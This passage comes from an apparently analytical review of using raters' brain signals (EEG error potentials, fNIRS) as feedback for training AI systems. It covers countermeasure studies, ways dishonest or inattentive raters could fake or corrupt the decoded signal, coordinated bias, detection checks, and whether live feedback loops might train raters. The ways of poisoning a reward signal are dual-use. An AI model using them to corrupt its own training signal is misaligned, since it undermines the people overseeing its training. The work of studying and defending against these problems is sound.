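Participants' ratings changed as instructed, but their brain response fell by a similar amount whether they were trying to feel more or less. Sambuco and colleagues attribute the fall to the effort of doing a second task while looking at the picture. The change in feeling that people reported was almost uncorrelated with the change in their late positive potential (r = 0.06). A decoder that used signals from the whole scalp separated emotional from neutral pictures with 75.2 percent accuracy, but separated "enhance" from "suppress" with only 55.1 percent accuracy, which was not reliably better than chance.

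If this result applies to raters, someone who tries to feel more strongly about an AI system's output could make their brain response smaller. The participants weren't trying to fool a decoder, though, and reappraisal is only one method. Timing may also matter. In *Is reappraisal always effective in modifying emotional reactions in females?*, brain responses did change in the instructed direction, but they rose mainly when women began to increase their reaction half a second after a picture appeared, and fell mainly when women prepared to decrease their reaction before it appeared.

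Evidence on changing the brain's response to wins and losses is also mixed. Sai, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Individual differences in the habitual use of cognitive reappraisal*, cite earlier experiments in which instructions to reappraise changed the brain's response to rewards. But in *Emotional Context Modulates Neural Prediction‐Error Encoding*, positive, neutral or negative emotional contexts did not reliably change people's average response to winning or losing. Trying in a general way to be in a good mood while rating may therefore have little effect.

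### A recognition test that gives feedback

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of mental countermeasures*, measured people's responses to items and to feedback about those items while some participants used a countermeasure. They randomly assigned 90 people to three groups of 30 and analysed the EEG of 29 in each. Two groups stole a ring from a drawer, and the third walked around the same room without stealing anything. The target was a wallet that everyone saw in the room.

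The test showed the words "ring", "wallet", "watch", "necklace", "bracelet" and "earring" 60 times each. As in the older three-stimulus test, the thieves had to deny recognising the ring. One group of thieves also silently thought of their first name when they saw one irrelevant item and their surname when they saw another.

After each answer, a star appeared for 2.5 seconds while a lie detector supposedly analysed the EEG. The screen then showed "+4" for an apparent truth or "−2" for an apparent lie. The feedback was genuine for the wallet, but the computer chose it at random for everything else.

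Zheng and colleagues measured the P300 to the item. They also measured two responses to the feedback, the feedback-related negativity at about 240 milliseconds and the *feedback-P300* at about 460 milliseconds. The table shows how well the difference between the ring and the irrelevant items separated each group of thieves from the innocent group, with 0.5 being chance.

| Measure | Thieves without countermeasures | Thieves with countermeasures |
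|---|---|---|
| P300 to the item | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Early feedback response | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Feedback-P300 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| All three combined | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The countermeasure reduced the difference in P300 responses to the items from 6.08 to 2.71 microvolts but had no detectable effect on either feedback response. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the thieves cared about the verdict on the ring whether or not they used a countermeasure.

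This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use feedback responses, but the evidence that the countermeasure did not affect them is weak. The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses explain the data. These favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by 2.49 to 1 for the early response and 1.57 to 1 for the feedback-P300, both below the researchers' own threshold of 3 to 1 for moderate evidence. The apparent improvement from 0.80 to 0.86 could also be due to chance.

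More importantly, nobody tried to manipulate the response to the feedback. The thieves thought of their names when they saw the items. The feedback arrived almost four seconds after each item appeared, so they would have had time to prepare a second secret thought for the feedback on "watch" or "necklace". Their feedback responses also depended mainly on which item the verdict concerned. The difference between responses to the ring and to the irrelevant items did not reliably depend on whether the verdict was good or bad. An AI system trained on such a signal might learn what matters to a rater without learning whether the rater approves of it.

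### How a rater differs from a suspect

A suspect may face prison if the test reveals the one fact they are hiding, while most raters have nothing to hide and mainly want to finish the work with less effort. A few raters might have a stronger motive, such as wanting a chatbot to share their politics or being paid by a competitor.

Raters have much more time to practise than a suspect, who might take only one test. A rater could judge thousands of outputs over several months and, in a live system, may also see the robot or chatbot respond. An examiner has no reason to show a suspect the chart. But a suspect can read how examiners score a CIT, while a rater may know only that the decoder is supposed to detect approval or errors.

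The suspect can also try to beat the test by changing their responses to the comparison items. In an ErrP system, the decoder usually scores each event separately, so a rater can't hide their opinion of one movement by reacting to the others. If they reacted to every movement, all of them would look bad and the robot wouldn't learn which to choose. When a system infers a preference between two answers, it compares the rater's responses to them, so the rater only needs to change one.

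Calibration gives a dishonest rater an opportunity to cheat that a suspect lacks. If a rater silently counts backward whenever the calibration video shows a mistake, the decoder may learn to recognise the counting instead of the ErrP. The rater could then fake an error signal at any time by counting. Kim and colleagues avoided this by fitting each person's decoder to recordings of the other participants. That approach would be harder with fNIRS, because Santaniello and colleagues found decoders difficult to transfer between people and got better results after calibrating them with some of the new person's data.

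### Raters who stop watching

Inattention requires no skill and may be the most common problem. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) points out that a missing ErrP can mean either that the person approves or that they gave no feedback. A decoder that treats a missing ErrP as approval will reward a robot for whatever it does while the rater isn't paying attention.

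Suppose a decoder reports an error after 67 percent of mistakes and 33 percent of correct movements. The gap of 34 percentage points is what the robot learns from. If the rater misses a random 30 percent of events, and the decoder reports an error in 33 percent of those regardless, the rate for mistakes falls to

0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.33 ≈ 0.57.

The gap is now about 24 points. The robot will learn more slowly, but still in the right direction. Inattention does more harm if it follows a pattern. For example, if raters always lose interest near the end of a long task, the robot gets little feedback on the mistakes it makes there.

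### Raters who move

Raters could also contaminate the recording by moving. Kim and colleagues kept only EEG frequencies between 1 and 20 hertz. This removes a lot of muscle activity, which is strongest at higher frequencies, but leaves most of the signal from blinks and eye movements. A rater would still have to discover which movements make the decoder detect an error, and most might not.

Researchers can check for movement, but this can mean discarding data. Yasuhara and Nambu recorded muscle activity in both forearms and discarded trials in which it was too high. This removed between 16 and 19 percent of trials in each condition, although participants had no reason to cheat. Forearm sensors would also miss movement elsewhere, such as a clenched toe. Zhang and colleagues concluded from the timing and scalp location of their satisfaction signal that it came from judging the image rather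 than from moving. This is useful evidence about honest raters, but it doesn't show what the decoder would do if someone moved on purpose.

### Raters who imagine something else

A rater who wants to hide disapproval has to weaken an ErrP, which they could try to do by looking at the screen while thinking about something else. To make a good movement look bad, they would have to produce something resembling an ErrP within a fraction of a second of the movement, which they may not have predicted. Mental arithmetic is probably too slow for this, but it might work better against fNIRS, which is slower and, as Santaniello and colleagues explain, tracks sustained states such as mental workload.

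Adopting a different goal may be an easier method. In Yasuhara and Nambu's experiment, moving the cursor left was correct when a blue rectangle appeared on the left and an error when it appeared on the right, so which movements produced an ErrP depended on the goal. A dishonest rater could privately decide that they want the robot arm to knock over the bottle, then watch for it to miss. If they can take this goal seriously, their brain might produce a genuine ErrP whenever the arm avoids the bottle.

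In that case, the rater could fake the feedback even if ErrPs were completely automatic. The rater also wouldn't need to know anything about the decoder. None of the experiments above shows that this attack would work, because the participants followed the experimenter's goal and had no competing one. A rater with a competing goal may still react when the bottle falls, because they know it should stay upright.

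The effect of successful reversals is easy to calculate. Suppose the decoder is right with probability a, and the rater reverses the signal on a share f of the items. On the honest items, the output agrees with the rater's true preference with probability a. On the reversed items, it agrees only when the decoder makes a mistake, with probability 1 − a. Overall agreement is

(1 − f) × a + f × (1 − a) = a + f(1 − 2a).

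Yasuhara and Nambu's accuracy without a ball suggests a value for a of about 0.67. If the rater reverses 30 percent of the items, agreement is

0.67 + 0.3 × (1 − 1.34) ≈ 0.57.

The formula assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the decoder is equally accurate on both, that it reads faked responses as well as real ones, and that every attempted reversal works. If only half of the attempts work and the others leave the signal unchanged, f is effectively 0.15 and agreement is about 0.62. Real fakers would probably do less damage than the formula predicts, at least without practice, but they could choose to fake their responses to the items that matter most.

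### Raters who share a bias

Collecting signals from more people reduces the effect of random errors. If 25 honest raters see the same item and each rater's decoder is independently right 67 percent of the time, the majority is right about 96 percent of the time. If each rater also reverses their signal on a different, random 30 percent of items, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time with 25 raters and 92 percent with 101, and its accuracy keeps rising as more raters are added.

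Faked signals don't average out if everyone reverses the same items. On those items, each rater's decoder agrees with the true preference only 33 percent of the time, so the majority vote of 25 decoders is wrong about 96 percent of the time. Adding more raters makes the majority even more likely to be wrong.

Coordinating most of the raters would be difficult, but a small group can decide a close question. Suppose 52 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and a tenth of all raters, drawn evenly from both sides, agree to favour B. Support for A falls to

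0.9 × 0.52 ≈ 0.47,

and B wins. Decoder errors would bring both figures closer to 50 percent without changing the winner, given enough raters. Close questions are common in this kind of work. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT model in 2022, the people who compared its answers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

Raters could also share a bias without coordinating. If ErrPs depend partly on surprise, many honest raters could produce one when a robot does something unusual but sensible, and the robot would then learn to be predictable.

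### Would a button be any safer?

If a system asks raters to press a button, a dishonest rater can press the wrong one without needing a private goal or a secret thought. Brain signals are probably harder to fake. Sambuco and colleagues' participants shifted their ratings in both directions on instruction but could not do the same with their brain response. No AI experiment has made the equivalent comparison by paying the same raters both to mislead a brain decoder and to press the wrong button.

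Being harder to fake doesn't make a signal more accurate. The table applies the same formula to three channels: a decoder with 67 percent accuracy, a decoder with the 81 percent accuracy that Zhang and colleagues achieved under favourable conditions, and an honest button press, which is assumed to match the rater's preference 95 percent of the time.

| Share of items reversed | Decoder, 67 percent | Decoder, 81 percent | Button, 95 percent |
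|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 10 percent | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 30 percent | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 50 percent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Even if raters misuse a button on 30 percent of items, it is slightly more accurate than the weaker decoder is when nobody fakes their brain signals. The decoder could still be more useful against a coordinated group, because averaging across raters removes its random errors but cannot correct a false answer that the whole group gives. This holds only if the group cannot fake the brain signal too.

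Paid workers who cut corners may be a bigger problem than saboteurs. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the crowd workers they hired to summarise texts had used a language model to do it. Rating a summary is a different task from writing one, but workers can hand either to software. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI system he had built to answer online surveys passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks. Brain signals are harder to delegate because a person has to wear the cap, but that person can still fail to watch, and an ErrP system may count their boredom as approval.

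### What could researchers do about it?

Keeping the decoder's details and scores secret would make it harder for raters to learn to fake signals by trial and error. In the famous-faces experiment, people evened out their gaze only after seeing their own results. Secrecy is less effective in a live system, where the robot's behaviour reveals something about the score. It also doesn't stop a rater who adopts a private goal, and it prevents outsiders from checking what the decoder measures.

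*Catch trials* are items to which the researcher already knows the answer, such as a robot obviously dropping a cup. When the decoder is often wrong, one trial is weak evidence of whether a rater is paying attention, but a larger set would be a workable test. Suppose the decoder detects an ErrP in 67 percent of trials for an attentive rater and 33 percent for an inattentive one. With 25 dropped cups, the attentive rater would produce at least 13 detections about 96 percent of the time, and the inattentive rater about 4 percent of the time. The test wouldn't catch someone who reacts honestly to dropped cups and fakes only on political questions, where the researcher has no agreed answer to check against.

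Extra sensors can reveal some kinds of cheating. An eye tracker shows whether the rater is looking at the screen, and muscle sensors detect some movements. Eye and mouse movements may also carry information about preferences. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports small tests in which human judges and an AI judge both preferred answers from a language model trained with these signals to answers from one trained with a reward based on text alone. But people can choose where to look and how to move a mouse, so these signals are useful mainly as a cross-check.

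Averaging several measures can work less well than using one alone. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the feedback-P300 alone scored 0.86 against countermeasures, while the average of all three measures scored 0.79 because it included the P300 that the countermeasure had weakened. Looking for disagreement between the measures might work better than averaging them, but honest people's measures also disagree, so a strict rule would lead to many false accusations.

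Researchers could also ask raters to press a button on some items and compare their responses with the decoded signal. In the earlier example, the two should agree about 67 percent of the time if the rater is honest. If the rater reverses 30 percent of their brain signals but presses the button honestly, agreement falls to 57 percent, and detecting the difference with reasonable confidence would take roughly 140 items. A rater who adopts a private goal and presses the button to match it would keep agreement at 67 percent and pass the check.

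## Could the feedback loop train the raters?

A rater who never tries to cheat could still end up producing different brain signals, because a system that responds to those signals also gives the rater feedback about them. If a robot arm slows down whenever the decoder detects an ErrP, for example, the rater sees an effect of their own brain activity. People training with a disc on a screen get similar feedback, but they know that it is feedback and that somebody designed it to train them.

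Neurofeedback doesn't require either of those things. In *Mechanisms of brain self-regulation*, Sitaram, Sanchez-Corzo and colleagues (2024) call neurofeedback *implicit* when the signal changes the task and people don't know they are training. Their example is a video game that gets harder or easier depending on the player's brain activity. A robot that changes its behaviour in response to an ErrP fits this description, even if its engineers didn't intend to train anyone.

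Among the AI experiments, only the few live systems, such as the one Gehrke and colleagues built, had a loop of this kind. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025), by Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, describes plans to use fNIRS signals to adjust an agent while the person watches. None of these researchers tested whether the loop changed the rater's brain responses, so the evidence comes from neurofeedback and from brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands.

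### What unintended learning needs

For the loop to train a rater, the outcome should depend on the rater's signal and follow it soon enough. The rater also needs to care about the outcome and repeat the process many times. The evidence for these conditions is uneven.

Comparisons of real and sham feedback show that it matters whether feedback depends on the signal, but Sitaram and colleagues note that few studies have varied how strongly it depends on it. *Alpha Neurofeedback Has a Positive Effect* describes an experiment that mixed valid, neutral and false feedback. Alpha power tended to fall over time, and valid feedback helped people maintain it but did not raise it above its starting level. Feedback might similarly keep a rater's response from fading.

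The best evidence on delay comes from Belinskaia, Smetanin and colleagues (2020), in *Short-delay neurofeedback facilitates training of the parietal alpha rhythm*. They asked 40 people to smooth the pulsating outline of a circle and told them not to use any conscious strategy. For three groups, the outline became smoother as their own alpha rhythm grew stronger, with a delay of 244, 494 or 744 milliseconds. A fourth group saw a circle controlled by another person's EEG.

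During half an hour of training, alpha rose more in all three real-feedback groups than in the fourth group. The length of the delay made more difference after training. Across the 27 people with usable data from real feedback, those with shorter delays had a larger lasting increase in the number of alpha bursts. Belinskaia and colleagues suggest that fast feedback works better because it arrives during the burst. The evidence is limited because each group had only eight to ten people with usable data, and the groups did not differ reliably in how much their average alpha power had grown.

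Longer delays make learning harder but don't rule it out. Oblak, Lewis-Peacock and Sulzer (2017), in *Self-regulation strategy, feedback timing and hemodynamic properties modulate learning*, had people search for a hidden target by rotating a striped pattern with two buttons. The feedback came from a simulated brain, so the researchers could change its timing. When the feedback updated continuously, people found the target fastest if it was immediate and slowest if it arrived six seconds late. But the fMRI experiments on faces changed people's opinions even though the feedback came several seconds late.

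People in Oblak and colleagues' experiment did better with continuous feedback than with a single score after each attempt. But a computer model of automatic learning, which used no deliberate strategy, learned more reliably from separate scores when the feedback had the delay and blur of an fMRI signal. A chatbot that answers once per message also gives feedback in separate steps, so the model's result may be more relevant than the human one to a rater who isn't trying to learn. Little human evidence is available to check this, because only two of the studies that Galang and colleagues reviewed gave intermittent feedback.

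Raters would easily get enough repetition. Ossadtchi, Shamaeva and colleagues (2017) found in *Neurofeedback learning modifies the incidence rate of alpha spindles* that two days of training were enough to raise alpha power, and a rater might work for months.

It is less clear how much people have to care about the outcome. Extra rewards made no detectable difference in Galang and colleagues' meta-analysis, perhaps because success is rewarding by itself. According to *Success and failure of controlling the real‐time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback*, activity in the striatum, a region involved in processing rewards, reflected whether people were succeeding on the feedback display. Raters might likewise find it rewarding to watch a robot stop knocking over cups, but a bored rater may not care what the robot does.

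Most of this research trained rhythms that are always present, while an ErrP is a brief response to an event. *The Cybathlon BCI race* (Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues, 2018) notes that brain-computer interface researchers generally think people can learn only limited control over such evoked responses. If so, ErrPs may be harder to train than alpha.

### When the user and the decoder both learn

Perdikis and colleagues trained two men with paralysed legs and limited use of their arms for the 2016 Cybathlon, a competition for people with disabilities who use assistive technology. Each man controlled a runner in a computer game by imagining movements of both hands or both feet. The right command on each coloured section of the track sped the runner up, and a wrong one slowed it down. A runner under perfect control would finish the race in 54 seconds, and one that received no commands would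 take 162.

The first man had 35 training sessions over about six months, and the second had 16 over about three months. Both improved a lot between their first four sessions and their last four.

| Measure | First man, early | First man, late | Second man, early | Second man, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average race time | 139 seconds | 117 seconds | 146 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Correct commands | 54 percent | 94 percent | 82 percent | 97 percent |

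These gains could have come from the men, the decoder or the game. Perdikis and colleagues separated these possible causes by recalibrating each man's decoder only twice and by training possible replacements after each session. They discarded most of the replacements, which performed about the same as the existing decoder.

Second, they measured how much the men's EEG differed between imagining hand movements and imagining foot movements. Their measure compares the gap between the two sets of recordings with the variation within each set, so it doesn't depend on the decoder's output. The difference grew gradually in both men and kept growing after the last recalibration, when the decoder was no longer changing. The researchers argue that a sudden switch to a better mental strategy would have produced a jump.

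Some of the improvement in race times came from the game. When the first man tried a new way of issuing one command, his average time fell from 130 to 112 seconds. These averages cover ten races with each method from a period when he was switching between them, so learning probably explains little of the drop. His EEG patterns also became more distinct while he used the new method, but not with the earlier ones. The design of a system may therefore affect how much its user learns.

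The two men had the two fastest times in the qualifying races, and the second man won the final. The first man finished fourth after his EEG pattern for imagined hand movements disappeared, so his learned control wasn't reliable under pressure. The study had only two participants and no control group, but its direct measurements make it good evidence that people can learn while using a decoder.

Later Cybathlon teams have trained people for longer. Korik, McCreadie and colleagues (2022), in *Competing at the Cybathlon championship for people with disabilities*, describe a man with tetraplegia who trained intermittently over ten years for three events. *Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training* follows another competitor, who won a 2019 event in 183 seconds and had the best time in the 2020 competition, 172 seconds. Race times alone can't show whether the person or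 the decoder improved, so it is useful to measure the EEG itself.

Perdikis and colleagues recommend recalibrating the decoder rarely, because users find it hard to adapt to one that keeps changing. An AI company that wants to avoid training its raters might therefore recalibrate often. This could slow the raters' learning, but it could also hide it, because the decoder would keep adjusting to their changed signals.

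### One rater's agent and a thousand raters' model

How strongly the loop could train someone depends on who else supplies feedback and how soon the system changes. The example here compares a personal agent that learns from one rater with a large model trained on labels from 1,000 raters. Its numbers are invented, except the decoder's 67 percent accuracy, which comes from an earlier ErrP experiment.

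Five seconds after each action, the personal agent either repeats it, if the decoder reports approval, or tries something else. It therefore repeats 67 percent of the actions that the rater's brain approves of and 33 percent of those it disapproves of. The difference measures how much the agent's behaviour depends on the rater's response:

0.67 − 0.33 = 0.34.

The large model learns from the same number of labels from each rater, but the company trains it three months later. Assume that the model's chance of repeating a kind of action equals the share of labels that approve of it. If one rater switched from always disapproving to always approving, the chance would change by

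0.34 / 1,000 = 0.00034.

The last row of the table shows how different these figures are. It gives the number of responses a statistician would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the system responds to the rater at all, if they could observe one outcome after each response.

| | Personal agent | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before behaviour changes | 5 seconds | About 7.8 million seconds |
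| Effect of one rater's response | 0.34 | 0.00034 |
| Responses needed to detect the effect | About 60 | About 68 million |

The number of responses needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so an effect a thousand times smaller needs a million times as many. Brains don't learn by running significance tests, so the figure of 60 responses doesn't predict how quickly a rater would change. But a rater could give that many in an afternoon, and nobody could give 68 million.

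A personal agent could therefore plausibly train its rater, but a pooled model almost certainly couldn't do so through its own later behaviour. This is an inference from the conditions for learning, not an experimental result. The personal agent's five-second delay is about 20 times the shortest delay Belinskaia and colleagues tested, so any training effect might be weak or absent.

Pooling also protects raters only if nothing else in the session responds to their signals. A company might show raters a live attention score calculated from their EEG, or pay them a bonus when their decoded preference matches the majority's. Either would give them quick, personal feedback, even if the model wasn't trained until months later.

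### Three things the loop could change

Training could affect a rater in three ways, and only one would clearly help the people building the system. The rater might produce a *clearer signal of the same preference*. In a P300 speller, a person chooses a letter by attending to it while the rows and columns of a grid flash. *A P300-Based Brain-Computer Interface for Improving Attention* reports that about 30 minutes of training with feedback made responses to the chosen letter larger and responses to the others smaller. This is encouraging for ErrP systems because the P300, like the ErrP, is a brief response to an event. But the users were trying to make the speller work, and a rater may not be trying to make their ErrPs readable.

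The rater might instead learn to produce a *signal detached from preference*. *Beware* warns that training people to raise high-frequency EEG activity can lead them to tense their muscles. A rater might learn, without noticing, to tense their forehead when they want the robot to stop. Perdikis and colleagues guarded against this by blocking commands whenever extra sensors detected eye movements or facial muscle activity.

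Training can also change genuine brain activity without changing what that activity is supposed to measure. In *Neurofeedback and attention modulate somatosensory alpha oscillations but not pain perception*, people learned to change the balance of alpha between the two sides of the brain while they received brief, painful laser pulses to the hand. This did not change how much pain they felt. If a decoder had used alpha to estimate their pain, the training would have made its estimates wrong.

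Finally, the loop could produce a *changed preference*, as decoded neurofeedback seems to have done with faces. Changes in a signal sometimes come with changes in behaviour. *Neurofeedback-Linked Suppression of Cortical β Bursts Speeds Up Movement Initiation* describes a double-blind experiment in which people gained control of their beta activity within three days and began movements faster. But starting a movement sooner is very different from liking something new, so this is only weak evidence that the loop could change preferences.

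Which of these happens may depend on what the rater finds rewarding. If a rater dislikes seeing a robot spill water, and a detectable ErrP makes it stop, the loop rewards responses that the decoder can read. The rater could learn to produce a clearer signal, or to tense their forehead if that also stops the robot. If a chatbot instead becomes friendlier whenever the decoder detects approval, the rater is rewarded for approving of any answer, including ones they would otherwise have disliked. This is closer to the face experiment and seems the most likely way for a loop to change someone's preferences, but nobody has tested it with a chatbot.

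### How researchers could tell them apart

A better decoder score doesn't show which change has occurred. Researchers could learn more by freezing the decoder and having raters use an ordinary button to judge the same outputs before and after weeks of working with the system.

They could also fit a second decoder beforehand and never let it influence the agent. It should use different evidence, such as other electrodes or pupil size, because a decoder that reads the same features would make the same mistakes. The table shows what each kind of change would probably look like if it happened alone.

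| What changed | Button ratings of the fixed set | Live decoder's agreement with the ratings | Second decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer signal | Stay the same | Rises | Agrees with the ratings at least as well as before |
| Signal detached from preference | Stay the same | Falls | Agrees with the ratings as before, but less with the live decoder |
| Changed preference | Shift in the rewarded direction | Stays about the same | Shifts with the ratings |

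Raters' opinions could also change just because they had seen more of the system. To check this, researchers could show a comparison group a replay of how the agent behaved for somebody else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ratings of one kind of answer rise from 5.0 to 5.8 with the live agent and from 5.0 to 5.5 with the replay. The loop would then account for only

(5.8 − 5.0) − (5.5 − 5.0) = 0.3 points,

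and familiarity, or the agent's own persuasiveness, could explain the rest.

As with sham neurofeedback, raters may notice that a replayed agent isn't responding to them. To reduce this problem, *Alpha Neurofeedback Has a Positive Effect* used trials with only 50 seconds of feedback and mixed false-feedback trials with valid and neutral ones. Short replayed blocks would work well for testing whether a rater's signal depends on live feedback from moment to moment. They are less suitable for measuring a lasting change in preference, because whatever the rater learned in the live blocks would carry over. Measuring a lasting change needs a separate group that sees only replays.

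These changes can also occur together. A rater's signal might become clearer for robot movements but stop reflecting the rater's preferences for political answers, so the fixed set should cover each kind of output the system learns from. Researchers would need to repeat the ratings weeks later to see whether a change lasts.

### Can people consent to training nobody intended?

The two Cybathlon competitors agreed to months of training because they wanted to control the game. A rater who agrees to let a company record their brain activity has not agreed to be trained. A consent form that covers only how the company will store and use the recordings omits the possibility that the work could change the rater's brain responses or opinions.

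The company isn't trying to train raters, but training is a foreseeable side effect of a live system, and consent usually covers side effects as well as intended effects. No experiment has shown that the system would train raters, so the risk is not established. In the consent form, the company could reasonably explain that the system responds to the rater's brain signals, that similar feedback has changed brain activity and sometimes preferences in small experiments, and that nobody knows how likely this is during rating work.

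The company could explain all this without revealing the decoder's details or scores, because those might help raters fake their signals. It could also tell raters in advance that some sessions will contain replayed behaviour, without saying which ones.

The right to stop at any time protects raters less here than in most experiments. Taking off the cap doesn't undo what a rater has learned, and the rater may not know that anything has changed. If the company compared ratings from before and after the work, it could at least tell raters about any change it found.

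Personal agents raise the hardest cases because they have the strongest feedback loop and their users may be at home, with no researcher checking for changes. A person with a speech impairment who depends on a system like Zhang and colleagues' image generator to express what they want can't easily stop using it. They may also have few other ways to show that their preferences have changed or that the decoder is no longer accurate.
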